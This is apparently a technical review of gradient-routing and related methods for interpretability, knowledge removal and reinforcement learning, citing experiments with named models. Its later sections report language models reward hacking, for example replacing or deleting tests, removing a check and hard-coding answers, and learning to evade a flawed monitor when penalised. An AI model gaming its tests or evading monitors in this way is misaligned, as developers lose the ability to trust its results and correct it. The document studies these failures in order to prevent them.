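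For any single example, a tiny change in a threshold almost never switches a feature on or off, so the threshold gets no gradient. The average loss over many examples changes smoothly, because raising the threshold switches the feature off in examples whose scores lie just above it. The backward pass estimates this effect by giving the threshold a gradient only when a score falls within a narrow window around it, 0.001 wide in the experiments. If 2 scores out of 10,000 fall in the window, the density there is about 0.2 per unit, and raising the threshold by 0.01 should switch the feature off in roughly 0.2% of examples. The gradient combines the benefit of having fewer active features with the harm to the reconstruction.

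Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that this procedure is a standard statistical estimate of the true gradient of the expected loss. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. A developer with enough data can reduce both errors, but more data would not have corrected the unit that settled at 0.45.

JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B more faithfully than the earlier "Gated" design at the same sparsity, and at least as faithfully as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest scores. People and automated raters found the three designs' features about equally interpretable. Fewer than 0.06% of JumpReLU features fired on more than a tenth of all words or word pieces, and these tended to be harder to interpret. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for Alibaba's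 Qwen3 models.

The released autoencoder applies the exact hard threshold, since the window existed only in the backward pass. The language model under study never changed. But the autoencoder's thresholds depend on the training conditions. When *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise during training and aimed for 256 active features, the two noisiest settings ended with 122 and 203. An auditor should therefore count the active features in the finished autoencoder rather than rely on the target.

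### Discrete bottlenecks

A discrete bottleneck makes a network summarise its internal state as one symbol from a fixed list. In principle, a person can then check when each symbol occurs. In *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, Fang (2026) tried this with 64 symbols in models of small simulated robot worlds, and asked whether labels such as "red cube" should help train the symbols.

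When gradients from the labels entered the bottleneck through a Gumbel-Softmax, the model usually collapsed to about 2 of the 64 symbols. Four countermeasures kept between 4 and 17 symbols in use, but the model still named at most 9.2% of objects correctly, against 2.8% by chance. Fang's alternative blocks the label gradients with a detach, chooses symbols by a fixed random projection, and names them by counting which labels occur with each one. None of the 32 runs with this method collapsed. With 36 objects, accuracy was 97.2% if the system split symbols that several objects shared, and 22.2% if it didn't.

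Fang's experiments show that several settings of one estimator failed on a small task. That result is too narrow to support Fang's conclusion that label gradients can't enter a discrete layer without doing harm. The random projection is never trained, so it's less surprising that it didn't collapse.

In the finished model, the bottleneck picks the symbol with the highest score, and a table of counts supplies the symbol's name. Only the versions that failed used the smooth choice during training. The table limits what a reader learns, because it records which labels accompanied a symbol, and the model may use the symbol differently.

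### Learned masks in sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small OpenAI language models, trained on Python code, in which most weights are zero. After every optimiser step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, so the models are sparse in both training and deployment. They used the straight-through trick later, when searching a finished model for the circuit, or small set of components, that performs a given task.

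Each component gets a mask that is either on or off in the forward pass, and switching the mask off freezes the component at its average value. This on/off step has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The masks are trained to keep the fewest components that can still do the task. Across 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models with a similar training loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 components and 9 connections.

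The released model runs without masks. The masks were used only to find circuits, and the S-shaped curve was used only to tune the masks. A biased gradient can make the search miss a smaller circuit, and Gao and colleagues did have to remove some leftover components by hand. But it can't make a failing circuit look successful, because each circuit is tested with hard masks. When they deleted the circuit and kept everything else, performance collapsed. They also rescaled the pruned model's outputs before measuring its loss, and they say it's unclear whether this is principled.

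The size of the component list is more reliable than its exact contents. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) trained similar masks over 74,160 components of an image model, and two identical runs gave different results for about 3% of them, or more than 2,000. The OpenAI approach is also limited by computation, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense ones of similar ability.

Sparse attention differs because its masks stay in the model. Attention is how a transformer moves information between words, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) adds random on-off gates to the connections between them. The forward pass applies these gates, while the backward pass uses a smooth version, the Gumbel-Softmax, to compute the gradient. Barez and colleagues list more interpretable attention patterns as the benefit and the need to fine-tune an already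 trained model as the drawback.

An auditor should still check whether the deployed gates are random, because the forward pass may also change between training and deployment. Bengio and colleagues sampled their gates during training but used fixed cut-offs for testing. They had to tune those cut-offs because the obvious value of 0.5 switched on the wrong number of units.

### Obfuscated gradients

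Flat or misleading gradients can also cause people to misjudge a model when they test it. In the 2010s, many researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make an image classifier fail. They often tested a defence by using gradients to search for such inputs, and the defence looked robust if the search found few.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that models were often still vulnerable when a gradient-based search found no harmful inputs. Some defences contained steps without useful derivatives, some added randomness, and some had computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The harmful inputs still existed, but the gradients didn't lead to them. Of nine defences from a single conference, seven relied on this effect. Under better tests, six of those seven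 failed completely and one failed partly.

Evaluators learned from the episode that a failed search counts as evidence only if the gradient was informative. They now check for signs that it wasn't, such as a gradient-free method finding more failures than a gradient-based one, or failures becoming rarer when larger changes to the input are allowed. They also expect a test to take account of how the particular defence works. Tamper-resistance training calls for the same caution because it approximates gradients through simulated fine-tuning, and resistance to the simulated process is weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning that works differently.

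## Can masking gradients decide where in a network knowledge is stored?

Masking gradients can control which parameters learn from data a developer has labelled. In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting those parameters after training left a model close to one that had never trained on that data. It is less certain what happens with similar unlabelled data, which the rest of the network can learn from.

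The usual alternative, filtering dangerous texts out of the training data, works well when the labels are accurate, but accurate labels are expensive. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology texts, but only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous, so filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data. Filtering also produces only one model per training run, so a developer who wants to give vetted virologists a more knowledgeable model has to train a second one.

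### The routed derivative

Software computes gradients by treating the network as a graph. Each node v passes its value to later nodes u, its children, until the last node outputs the loss. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the loss to v is a sum over the children, in which each term multiplies the loss's sensitivity to u by u's sensitivity to v. Cloud and colleagues multiply each term by a further number α, which the developer chooses for each data point i and each connection:

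D̃ᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v→u) · D̃ᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v, summed over the children u of v.

Here D̃ᵢ(v) is the routed derivative of the loss on data point i with respect to v, and it equals 1 at the loss. If every α is 1, the formula gives ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection, and a negative α reverses its sign.

In PyTorch, masking a layer's output takes one line:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

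Applying a mask m to an output a leaves its value unchanged, because m·a + (1 − m)·a = a, but only the first term passes a gradient back. The table shows the calculation for a = 4.

| Mask | Value passed forward | Gradient multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −2 + 6 = 4 | −0.5 |

(With fractional masks, a computer's rounding can change the last digit.)

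### Digits, California and forests

Cloud and colleagues first tried this in 2024 on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. They used images of handwritten digits and a code of 32 numbers, and routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other.

To check the split, they trained two extra decoders, called certificates, each to reconstruct all ten digits from only one half of the code. Training the certificates did not affect the code. If the main decoder can draw a 3 and a certificate can't, the certificate's half probably holds little information about 3s. The certificate for the 5–9 half drew those digits well but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

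A certificate can only show that one particular decoder failed to recover the information. The clean split also needed a heavy penalty on large values in the code, which is an ordinary change to the loss. Without that penalty, an autoencoder trained on only half of the digits keeps enough information to reconstruct the others. With other settings, the certificates still did worse on the digits routed elsewhere, but the difference was less visible in the images.

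The second experiment used a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", the gradient could pass through only one dimension of the model's residual stream, the list of numbers that successive layers read and update. After training, the output word most closely aligned with that dimension was "California", followed closely by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, whose gradients had not been restricted in this way. Adding a single number to that dimension was enough to make the model write about California.

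The same paper introduced Expand, Route, Ablate, a procedure for removing knowledge. The developer adds new neurons to some layers, trains the model from scratch while routing the unwanted material to those neurons, and then deletes them. The paper compared this procedure with filtering on a 28-million-parameter model and a set of children's stories, 20% of which mentioned forests or trees. When some of these stories lacked labels, the procedure removed more knowledge than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

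A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, gives weaker evidence than its headline suggests. The researchers routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and by only 1.69 on virology. Virology showed the larger increase, as expected, only after the researchers briefly retrained the model on general text and on two virology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. The virology increase was still 0.17 when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words, so the damage was not limited to those words.

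High losses after deletion can also be misleading. With a negative learning rate, the original neurons learn to make the routed words less likely while the new neurons make them more likely. Deleting the new neurons would then leave a model that avoids those words, whether or not it still has the knowledge. Cloud and colleagues raised this worry, but their preliminary measurements suggest that such avoidance doesn't explain their results.

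### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version in December 2025, Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted knowledge. In their 64-million-parameter model, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons. Training then treats three kinds of data differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Parameters updated |
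| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled for removal | Whole network | Removable part only |
| Labelled as safe to keep | Removable part set to zero | The rest only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

After training, the developer sets the removable part to zero permanently.

Only the first row describes a gradient-only intervention. On data labelled as safe, the method also zeroes the removable parameters in the forward pass, which changes the model's predictions and loss at that step. This trains the rest of the network to work without those parameters, so we can't tell from results for the whole method how much the gradient mask achieves by itself.

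Selective Gradient Masking masks the gradients of parameters, whereas Cloud and colleagues mostly masked those of activations. Suppose the part of the network to be kept computes h = w₁x and then y = w₂h. Blocking the gradient at h on dangerous text stops w₁ from learning, but w₂ still learns because its gradient, (∂L/∂y)h for loss L, doesn't pass through the block. All earlier layers also lose any gradient that would have reached them through h, even in the removable parts that are supposed to learn from the text. Selective Gradient Masking computes every gradient as usual and then discards those for w₁ and w₂, so the removable parameters receive the same gradient as in ordinary training and the parameters to be kept receive none.

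The first experiment tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data to imitate a classifier that misses some. At every non-zero error rate tested, their method removed more Spanish than filtering, and it beat the older form of routing on both languages. The model's English was slightly worse than with filtering.

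They also measured leakage, which is how much the kept parameters learn from the stories that the classifier missed. In one run the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or word pieces). After deletion it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because every missed story trains the whole model. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. The decline in leakage with size is promising, but all of these models are tiny.

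The second experiment tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Here the label errors arose naturally, because Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article to a category, and articles outside the biology category also contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted each loss into a compute penalty, the share of ordinary training that a developer could have skipped and still reached the same loss.

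| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 96% | 67% | −15% |

The paper gives the penalty on general topics as 6% in some places and 5% in others. The filters have negative penalties because they use the freed computing time for other articles. By this measure, the three methods differ little on biology. The new method's advantage over the strict filter is that it keeps more knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but a developer who cares mainly about general performance might prefer to filter.

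The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million biology tokens for Selective Gradient Masking, 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for the strict one, but only 13 million for RMU, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. To check whether the masked model relearned slowly only because it was weaker in general, they compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar general loss. The masked model's biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two curves met. So some of the biology was probably only hidden, but most of it seems to have been absent.

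The network before deletion could also serve as an expert model for trusted users, but not with the default settings. With those settings, it had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before deletion, because so few parameters could learn it. Looser masking reduced that to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was 88%.

### GRAM and access control

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies this two-model idea to several kinds of knowledge at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each restricted topic to every layer, next to a large shared core. On virology text, for example, the core and the virology module both run, but only the module always learns from the text; the core learns from it some of the time. On general text, the core runs alone, or sometimes with a randomly chosen module, so that it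 learns to work both with and without modules. To serve a user without access to virology, the developer leaves out the virology module.

GRAM also combines interventions on the forward pass and on gradients. Leaving out a module changes the forward pass, but freezing the core affects only gradients, because the software runs the core on detached copies of its parameters. How often the core learns from restricted text is adjustable, and the main experiments set it to half the time. In a small model, raising it from never to always improved performance on general text and permitted topics, but the model also retained more knowledge of the removed topics.

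Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss as their model. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as one trained on all the data. They began with a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and restricted four of the 48 topics.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
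| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM, one run | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, five runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, applied after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio for removed topics is 0.77, close to the 0.78 of a model that never saw them. Both ratios are this high because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens is common to all stories. Fine-tuning largely undid MaxEnt's removal of topics. LoRA first trains a model without the restricted topics and then adds a small set of extra weights for each topic.

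The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on real text, with 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. One GRAM run matched five separately filtered models and used about a fifth of their total training compute.

LoRA did about as well as GRAM here, which weakens the case for routing during pretraining. The methods differed when the researchers switched on all four modules together, one of the 16 possible combinations. GRAM had never trained in that configuration, but its performance on virology stayed the same, while LoRA got worse on every kind of text. Roland and colleagues warn that small amounts of restricted text and a single pass through the data favour LoRA, so longer training might separate the two methods further.

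Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM and LoRA performed similarly to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for removed topics fell as the models grew. However, the ratio compares each model with an unrestricted one of the same size. They point out that the bigger models are still better at the forgotten material in absolute terms. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean that a large model is harmless. The results for the two largest sizes come from only one run each.

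The 5-billion-parameter run had an unexpectedly high score on permitted virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to how they summed gradients. Training software often sums the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM runs, this mixed gradients from general text into the modules' updates. The largest run instead froze each module on batches that weren't meant for it. When they tested this change at 200 million parameters, the score on permitted topics rose from 0.75 to 1.11 and the score on removed topics hardly changed.

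### A forward-pass rival and other criticisms

Another method separates knowledge by source without masking gradients. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give each source of text its own combination of neurons, called sinks, and that combination runs only when the model reads that source. Their 1-billion-parameter model treated about 6 million Wikipedia articles as separate sources. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. With an article's sinks off, the model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those repeated in other articles, much like a model retrained without the article. In a second test, with the Harry Potter books as the source, the model with their sinks off relearned the books no faster than a model that had never seen them.

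Ghosal and colleagues criticise gradient masking because it needs separate parameters for every source and stops the model from learning across sources. The first criticism holds when there are many sources. GRAM worked with up to 20 story topics, far fewer than 6 million articles, and removal became slightly weaker as topics were added. The second criticism applies more to strict masking than to GRAM, whose core learns from some restricted text.

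The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues, by contrast, that dangerous facts will end up in the designated part of the network if it is large enough, because that is the easiest place to store them. One commenter replied that leading developers will probably choose whichever method reduces performance less, which favours filtering. Another expected the gradient to carry dangerous knowledge back through the designated weights into earlier layers.

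That second objection applies to the older form of routing, which left some layers unmasked. On labelled data, Selective Gradient Masking discards the gradients of kept parameters in every layer, so this data cannot update them. When Shilov and colleagues left some of those parameters unmasked, general performance improved, but the overall trade-off became worse than with filtering.

### Why unlabelled data might follow labelled data

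Gradient masking can almost completely determine where a network stores invented facts. *LACUNA* (2026) trains models on personal details of made-up people and lets each group of profiles update only its own set of parameters. No other text mentions these people, so researchers know where the details are stored and can check whether an unlearning method edits the right parameters. Real knowledge is harder to confine because it also appears in unlabelled texts.

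Cloud and colleagues suggested that the designated part will absorb much of this knowledge too. Training on labelled data first creates useful features there. These features then reduce the prediction error on similar unlabelled text, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing.

Suppose predicting a fact requires a total weight of 1, split between a kept weight r and a removable weight m. The error is 1 − r − m, and each example moves every unmasked weight by the same small fraction of the error. Labelled examples move only m because r is masked, while unlabelled examples move both.

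| Training | Kept weight r | Removable weight m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering, half of the examples labelled | 1 | none |
| Routing, half labelled, in mixed order | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Routing, half labelled, labelled ones first | 0 | 1 |
| Routing, none labelled | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Filtering leaves the whole fact in the kept weight, because the unlabelled half of the data is enough to teach it. With routing, the removable weight has already learned part of the fact. If it learns the whole fact before the unlabelled examples arrive, those examples produce no error to correct.

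This can't be the whole explanation. If there were 30 kept weights for each removable one, as in a realistic network, the kept weights would end up with 15/16 of the fact in the mixed-order case, which is hard to reconcile with the low leakage in the Spanish experiment. Ghosal and colleagues give another reason why their own method works, which may also apply here. Shared neurons receive updates from every other text, and these tend to overwrite a rarely used fact. Sinks receive less interference, so the fact settles there first, and any copy in the shared neurons fades. Making the sinks of different articles overlap more led to slightly more leakage, which is consistent with this explanation.

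DEMix also gives each domain its own module, but runs only one module per layer at a time. It provides some of the best evidence that absorption requires the designated part to run on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix on the forest stories and found no absorption. Unlabelled forest stories trained the general module, and unless every forest story had a label, the model predicted forest stories better without the forest module than with it.

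GRAM lets all modules run on unlabelled text. In a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels missing, GRAM's compute ratio for removed topics was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. General performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would explain this difference, but Roland and colleagues say they haven't tested this directly.

Shilov and colleagues took a trained bilingual model, switched off all masking, and measured how strongly the gradients from each story would update each part of the network, relative to the size of that part's weights. Spanish stories mainly updated the removable part, and English stories mainly updated the kept part. This supports absorption, with two reservations. First, the model had trained with perfect labels, so the result shows that new data mainly updates the part that already holds similar knowledge, but not that this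 separation develops when labels are missing. Second, the kept part received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of these updates matters more than their size.

### Label errors that follow a pattern

Most of these experiments removed labels at random, so every unlabelled story had many labelled ones like it. Real classifiers make systematic errors, and may miss an entire subtopic or texts that describe a dangerous method in unusual language. In the toy example, half of a fact that is never labelled ends up in the kept weight, because nothing directs it elsewhere. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies monitors with systematic blind spots, though in reinforcement learning.

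There is some evidence that absorption reaches beyond the labelled examples. The California dimension also became associated with Oregon and Sacramento, and the virology model got worse at words that nobody had routed. Selective Gradient Masking still removed more biology than the weak filter, even though the Wikipedia classifier's mistakes weren't random. But in all these cases the unlabelled material was closely related to labelled material, often in the same document. A subtopic with its own vocabulary and facts would have much less in common with the labelled material, so absorption might be weaker.

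Marking a dangerous text as safe is probably worse than leaving it unlabelled, because Selective Gradient Masking then switches off the removable part while the model trains on that text, and the rest of the network has to learn the content. The Spanish experiments didn't test this, because every text marked as safe really was safe. In the Wikipedia experiment, the texts marked as safe were a random tenth of the articles without a biology label, and they probably included some biology. A developer can reduce this risk by marking only clear cases as safe and leaving doubtful texts unlabelled.

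A direct test would be to label every virology text except those about influenza, train the model, delete the virology module and measure how well the model still answers questions about influenza. If it did about as well as a model trained on data filtered using the same incomplete labels, absorption would have failed for that subtopic, even if the average score for virology looked good.

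## Can a reward be kept from training behaviour it was not aimed at?

A developer can prevent this to some extent by leaving the reward unchanged and controlling which parameters, or which words, it trains. In small experiments, this removed most of the cheating that a flawed reward encouraged. It also kept a penalty on a model's answers from changing its written reasoning, though in one of three environments the model lost nearly all of its reward as a result.

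The problem is harder in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because the model produces its own training data instead of learning from text that people wrote. Any behaviour that earns reward therefore becomes more common in the data, including behaviour that no label covers.

### How a reward reaches each word

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that it computes. In reinforcement learning it writes a whole attempt at a task, and a program or another model gives that attempt a reward R. The policy gradient turns the reward into an update:

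update ∝ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability the model assigned to this token, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The baseline b is usually the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt. The attempt's advantage is R − b. The update makes every token in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

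Suppose four attempts at a programming problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the two attempts that earned 1 each have an advantage of +0.5. If one of them solved the problem and the other deleted the test, the update reinforces the deletion as strongly as the solution. This is reward hacking, and it happens because the reward is flawed. But even a reward that measures exactly what the developer intended trains every token in the attempt, including reasoning that nobody meant to score.

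### What a penalty teaches

Developers often use a monitor, such as a keyword search or another language model, to detect reward hacking during training, and subtract a penalty from the reward when it flags an attempt. This works if the monitor catches every kind of hack. If it misses some kinds, the penalty makes those hacks the behaviour with the highest reward.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues show this with a toy task. The model earns 1 point for answering a simple question correctly. On questions about colour, it also earns 0.1 for each of four filler words, which stand in for a hack. The monitor flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". The last column applies the penalty of 10 that the researchers chose for this task.

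| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Flagged | Reward with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | no | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | no | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | yes | −9.9 |

The model learned to use both "indeed" and "actually" without the penalty, but consistently wrote "indeed" when the penalty was applied. Discarding the flagged attempts has the same weakness, because attempts using "indeed" then get the highest reward of those left.

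### Two adapters

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published an alternative called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning). The monitor only determines which parameters learn from an attempt at the target task, and never changes the attempt's reward.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two equally large groups of neurons to every layer, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Each training step then works as follows:

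1. The model attempts the target tasks with both adapters switched on, and the monitor checks the attempts.
2. Unflagged attempts update both adapters.
3. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with double the gradient.
4. The model also attempts some "anchor" tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, and these update only that adapter. Ideally, the anchor tasks offer no way to cheat.

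After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The mask on flagged attempts affects only gradients, since both adapters run whether or not the monitor raises a flag. But the anchor tasks change the forward pass, and they are the only part of the procedure that directly trains the model in the form users receive.

The doubling in step 3 keeps the monitor from indirectly acting as a penalty. If a flagged attempt trained only one of two equal adapters at normal strength, it would change the model about half as much as an unflagged attempt. The model would then learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones.

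Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would undo much of this, because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. Suppose every attempt would produce a gradient of 1 and the monitor flags half of the attempts. The retain adapter then receives an average gradient of 0.5 and the forget adapter 1.5, and Adam would rescale both to about 1. Ward and colleagues therefore base the running estimate on the gradient each adapter would have received without routing, which is 1 here, so the updates stay at 0.5 and 1.5.

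The baseline also needs correcting, so GRAFT averages only the unflagged attempts' rewards. Suppose two flagged attempts earn 1 each and two unflagged attempts earn 1 and 0. The average of all four is 0.75, which would give the unflagged attempts advantages of +0.25 and −0.75. Because only these two train the retain adapter, it would mostly learn what to avoid. With GRAFT's baseline, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

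### Why the model has less to gain from evasion

When flagged hacks are penalised, a model that switches to an unflagged but otherwise equally rewarding hack increases its reward by the full penalty. Training therefore strengthens whatever behaviour evades the monitor. Under GRAFT, the two hacks earn the same reward, so the complete model, with both adapters, gains nothing by switching.

This removes the reward for evasion, but undetected hacks can still train the retain adapter, because they earn a high reward and update both adapters. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the retain adapter might nevertheless learn little from them.

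First, the undetected hacks may never appear. If the model already gets the full reward from a hack that the monitor catches, other hacks would not increase its reward, so training would not favour them.

Second, the forget adapter may make the remaining updates smaller. When a model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its score is 1 − p. If the forget adapter has already raised the probability of a hack from 0.1 to 0.9, this gradient is 0.1 instead of 0.9 for each new example of the hack. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect.

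The third possible reason is absorption of undetected hacks into the forget adapter. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. In exploratory experiments, gradient sizes did not differ clearly between the adapters, although they had in Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model.

Choosing between finished models can bring back the pressure that the updates leave out, as it can with a stop-gradient. Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for most methods, including GRAFT, using the reward and the number of flagged hacks, because a real developer would see only those two measures.

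### Results with an 8-billion-parameter model

The main experiment trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which it has to combine given integers into a target number, using each exactly once. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test, and earns the full reward if the solution passes the returned test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the check that it used each number once, or by changing the problem. The monitor catches every case of the first hack and no cases of the other two.

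| Training method | Attempts that hack |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | about 26%, by removing the check |
| GRAFT's two adapters without routing, one deleted afterwards | about 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | up to 38%, by replacing the test |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model completely stopped replacing the test, so a developer relying on the monitor might have concluded that it no longer hacked. Ward and colleagues also worked out that a developer without GRAFT, judging only by the reward and the flagged hacks, would have released a penalty-trained model that hacked on 28% of its attempts.

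After deletion, the GRAFT model also beat the starting model on a version of the puzzle without loopholes, by 16 percentage points according to the paper's text and 19 according to its table. The adapters without routing did about as well, so routing explains the drop in hacking but not the gain in skill.

The experiment is weaker evidence about undetected hacks than the table suggests. Undetected hacks did not emerge during GRAFT training because the model had converged on replacing the test, so the forget adapter only had to contain behaviour that the monitor could see. The result is still useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that deleting the adapter removes undetected hacks that a model has learned.

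GRAFT's advantage also depends on how often the task allows cheating. When only half of the prompts had loopholes, inoculation prompting, which uses no monitor during training, matched GRAFT on both hacking and skill.

The behaviour the forget adapter learned was partly general. On a set of programming problems presented in the same two-file format, the model hacked 39.6% of the time before deletion and 9.9% after it, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. In most of these hacks, the model wrote the expected answers directly into the code, which it could not do in the puzzle. But the raised hack rate persisted in only one of five formats that differed more from the training format. An evaluator who used one of the other four would have seen almost no sign of the hacking, even with the forget adapter still in place.

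### Small models with hacks the monitor misses

The toy tasks test undetected hacks better, because in some of them the complete model kept using these hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, on six tasks, including the one with the filler words. In another, the model could earn reward by copying a list of numbers instead of sorting it. Penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect but left high rates of those it could not. GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method, and the model it produced still did better than the starting model at the intended tasks.

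In these experiments, however, the monitor did affect some of the rewards. The researchers couldn't find suitable anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they reused the same task and penalised attempts the monitor flagged. Anchors made up 128 of the 640 attempts in each step, so a fifth of the attempts trained the retain adapter directly against the monitor. In a separate test they used hack-free prompts as anchors, and the deployed model didn't hack at all. That test doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from the anchors.

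GRAFT often reduced hacking considerably even when the monitor missed hacks at random and caught only a tenth of those it could detect. Systematic gaps were more dangerous. Swapping the detectable and undetectable forms of the hacks in two of the question-answering tasks still left hacking at about zero, but the same swap in an addition task produced a model that hacked about 60% of the time. The researchers attribute the good results to a substantial share of the hacks remaining detectable. A developer can't verify that share without knowing about the hacks the monitor misses.

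GRAFT can also fail to teach the intended task. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model soon only copied the list, which left no correct attempts to reinforce. Penalties did slightly better there because they reduced the reward for copying. More generally, GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the intended tasks. One likely reason is that unflagged attempts train both adapters, so some useful skill ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed.

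This is why anchor tasks matter. Without them, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy environments and below the starting model's in a third environment. The larger model did not need anchors. It hacked on 0.4% of attempts without them and lost only about one percentage point of skill, though Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make anchors necessary there too. A developer who can't tell whether a task has loopholes may struggle to find anchors that certainly have none. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks, which people can check more thoroughly.

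### Imitating transcripts that contain hacks

The largest experiment used no reward. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate transcripts of more capable models working on programming tasks. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks had a label. The researchers then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without prompting it to look for ways to pass without doing the work.

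With that prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts each hacked on roughly 30% of the tasks, and a model trained with two adapters but no routing hacked on roughly 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as perfect filtering did. Without the prompt, the methods were harder to tell apart because most hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. In that setting, the adapters without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT.

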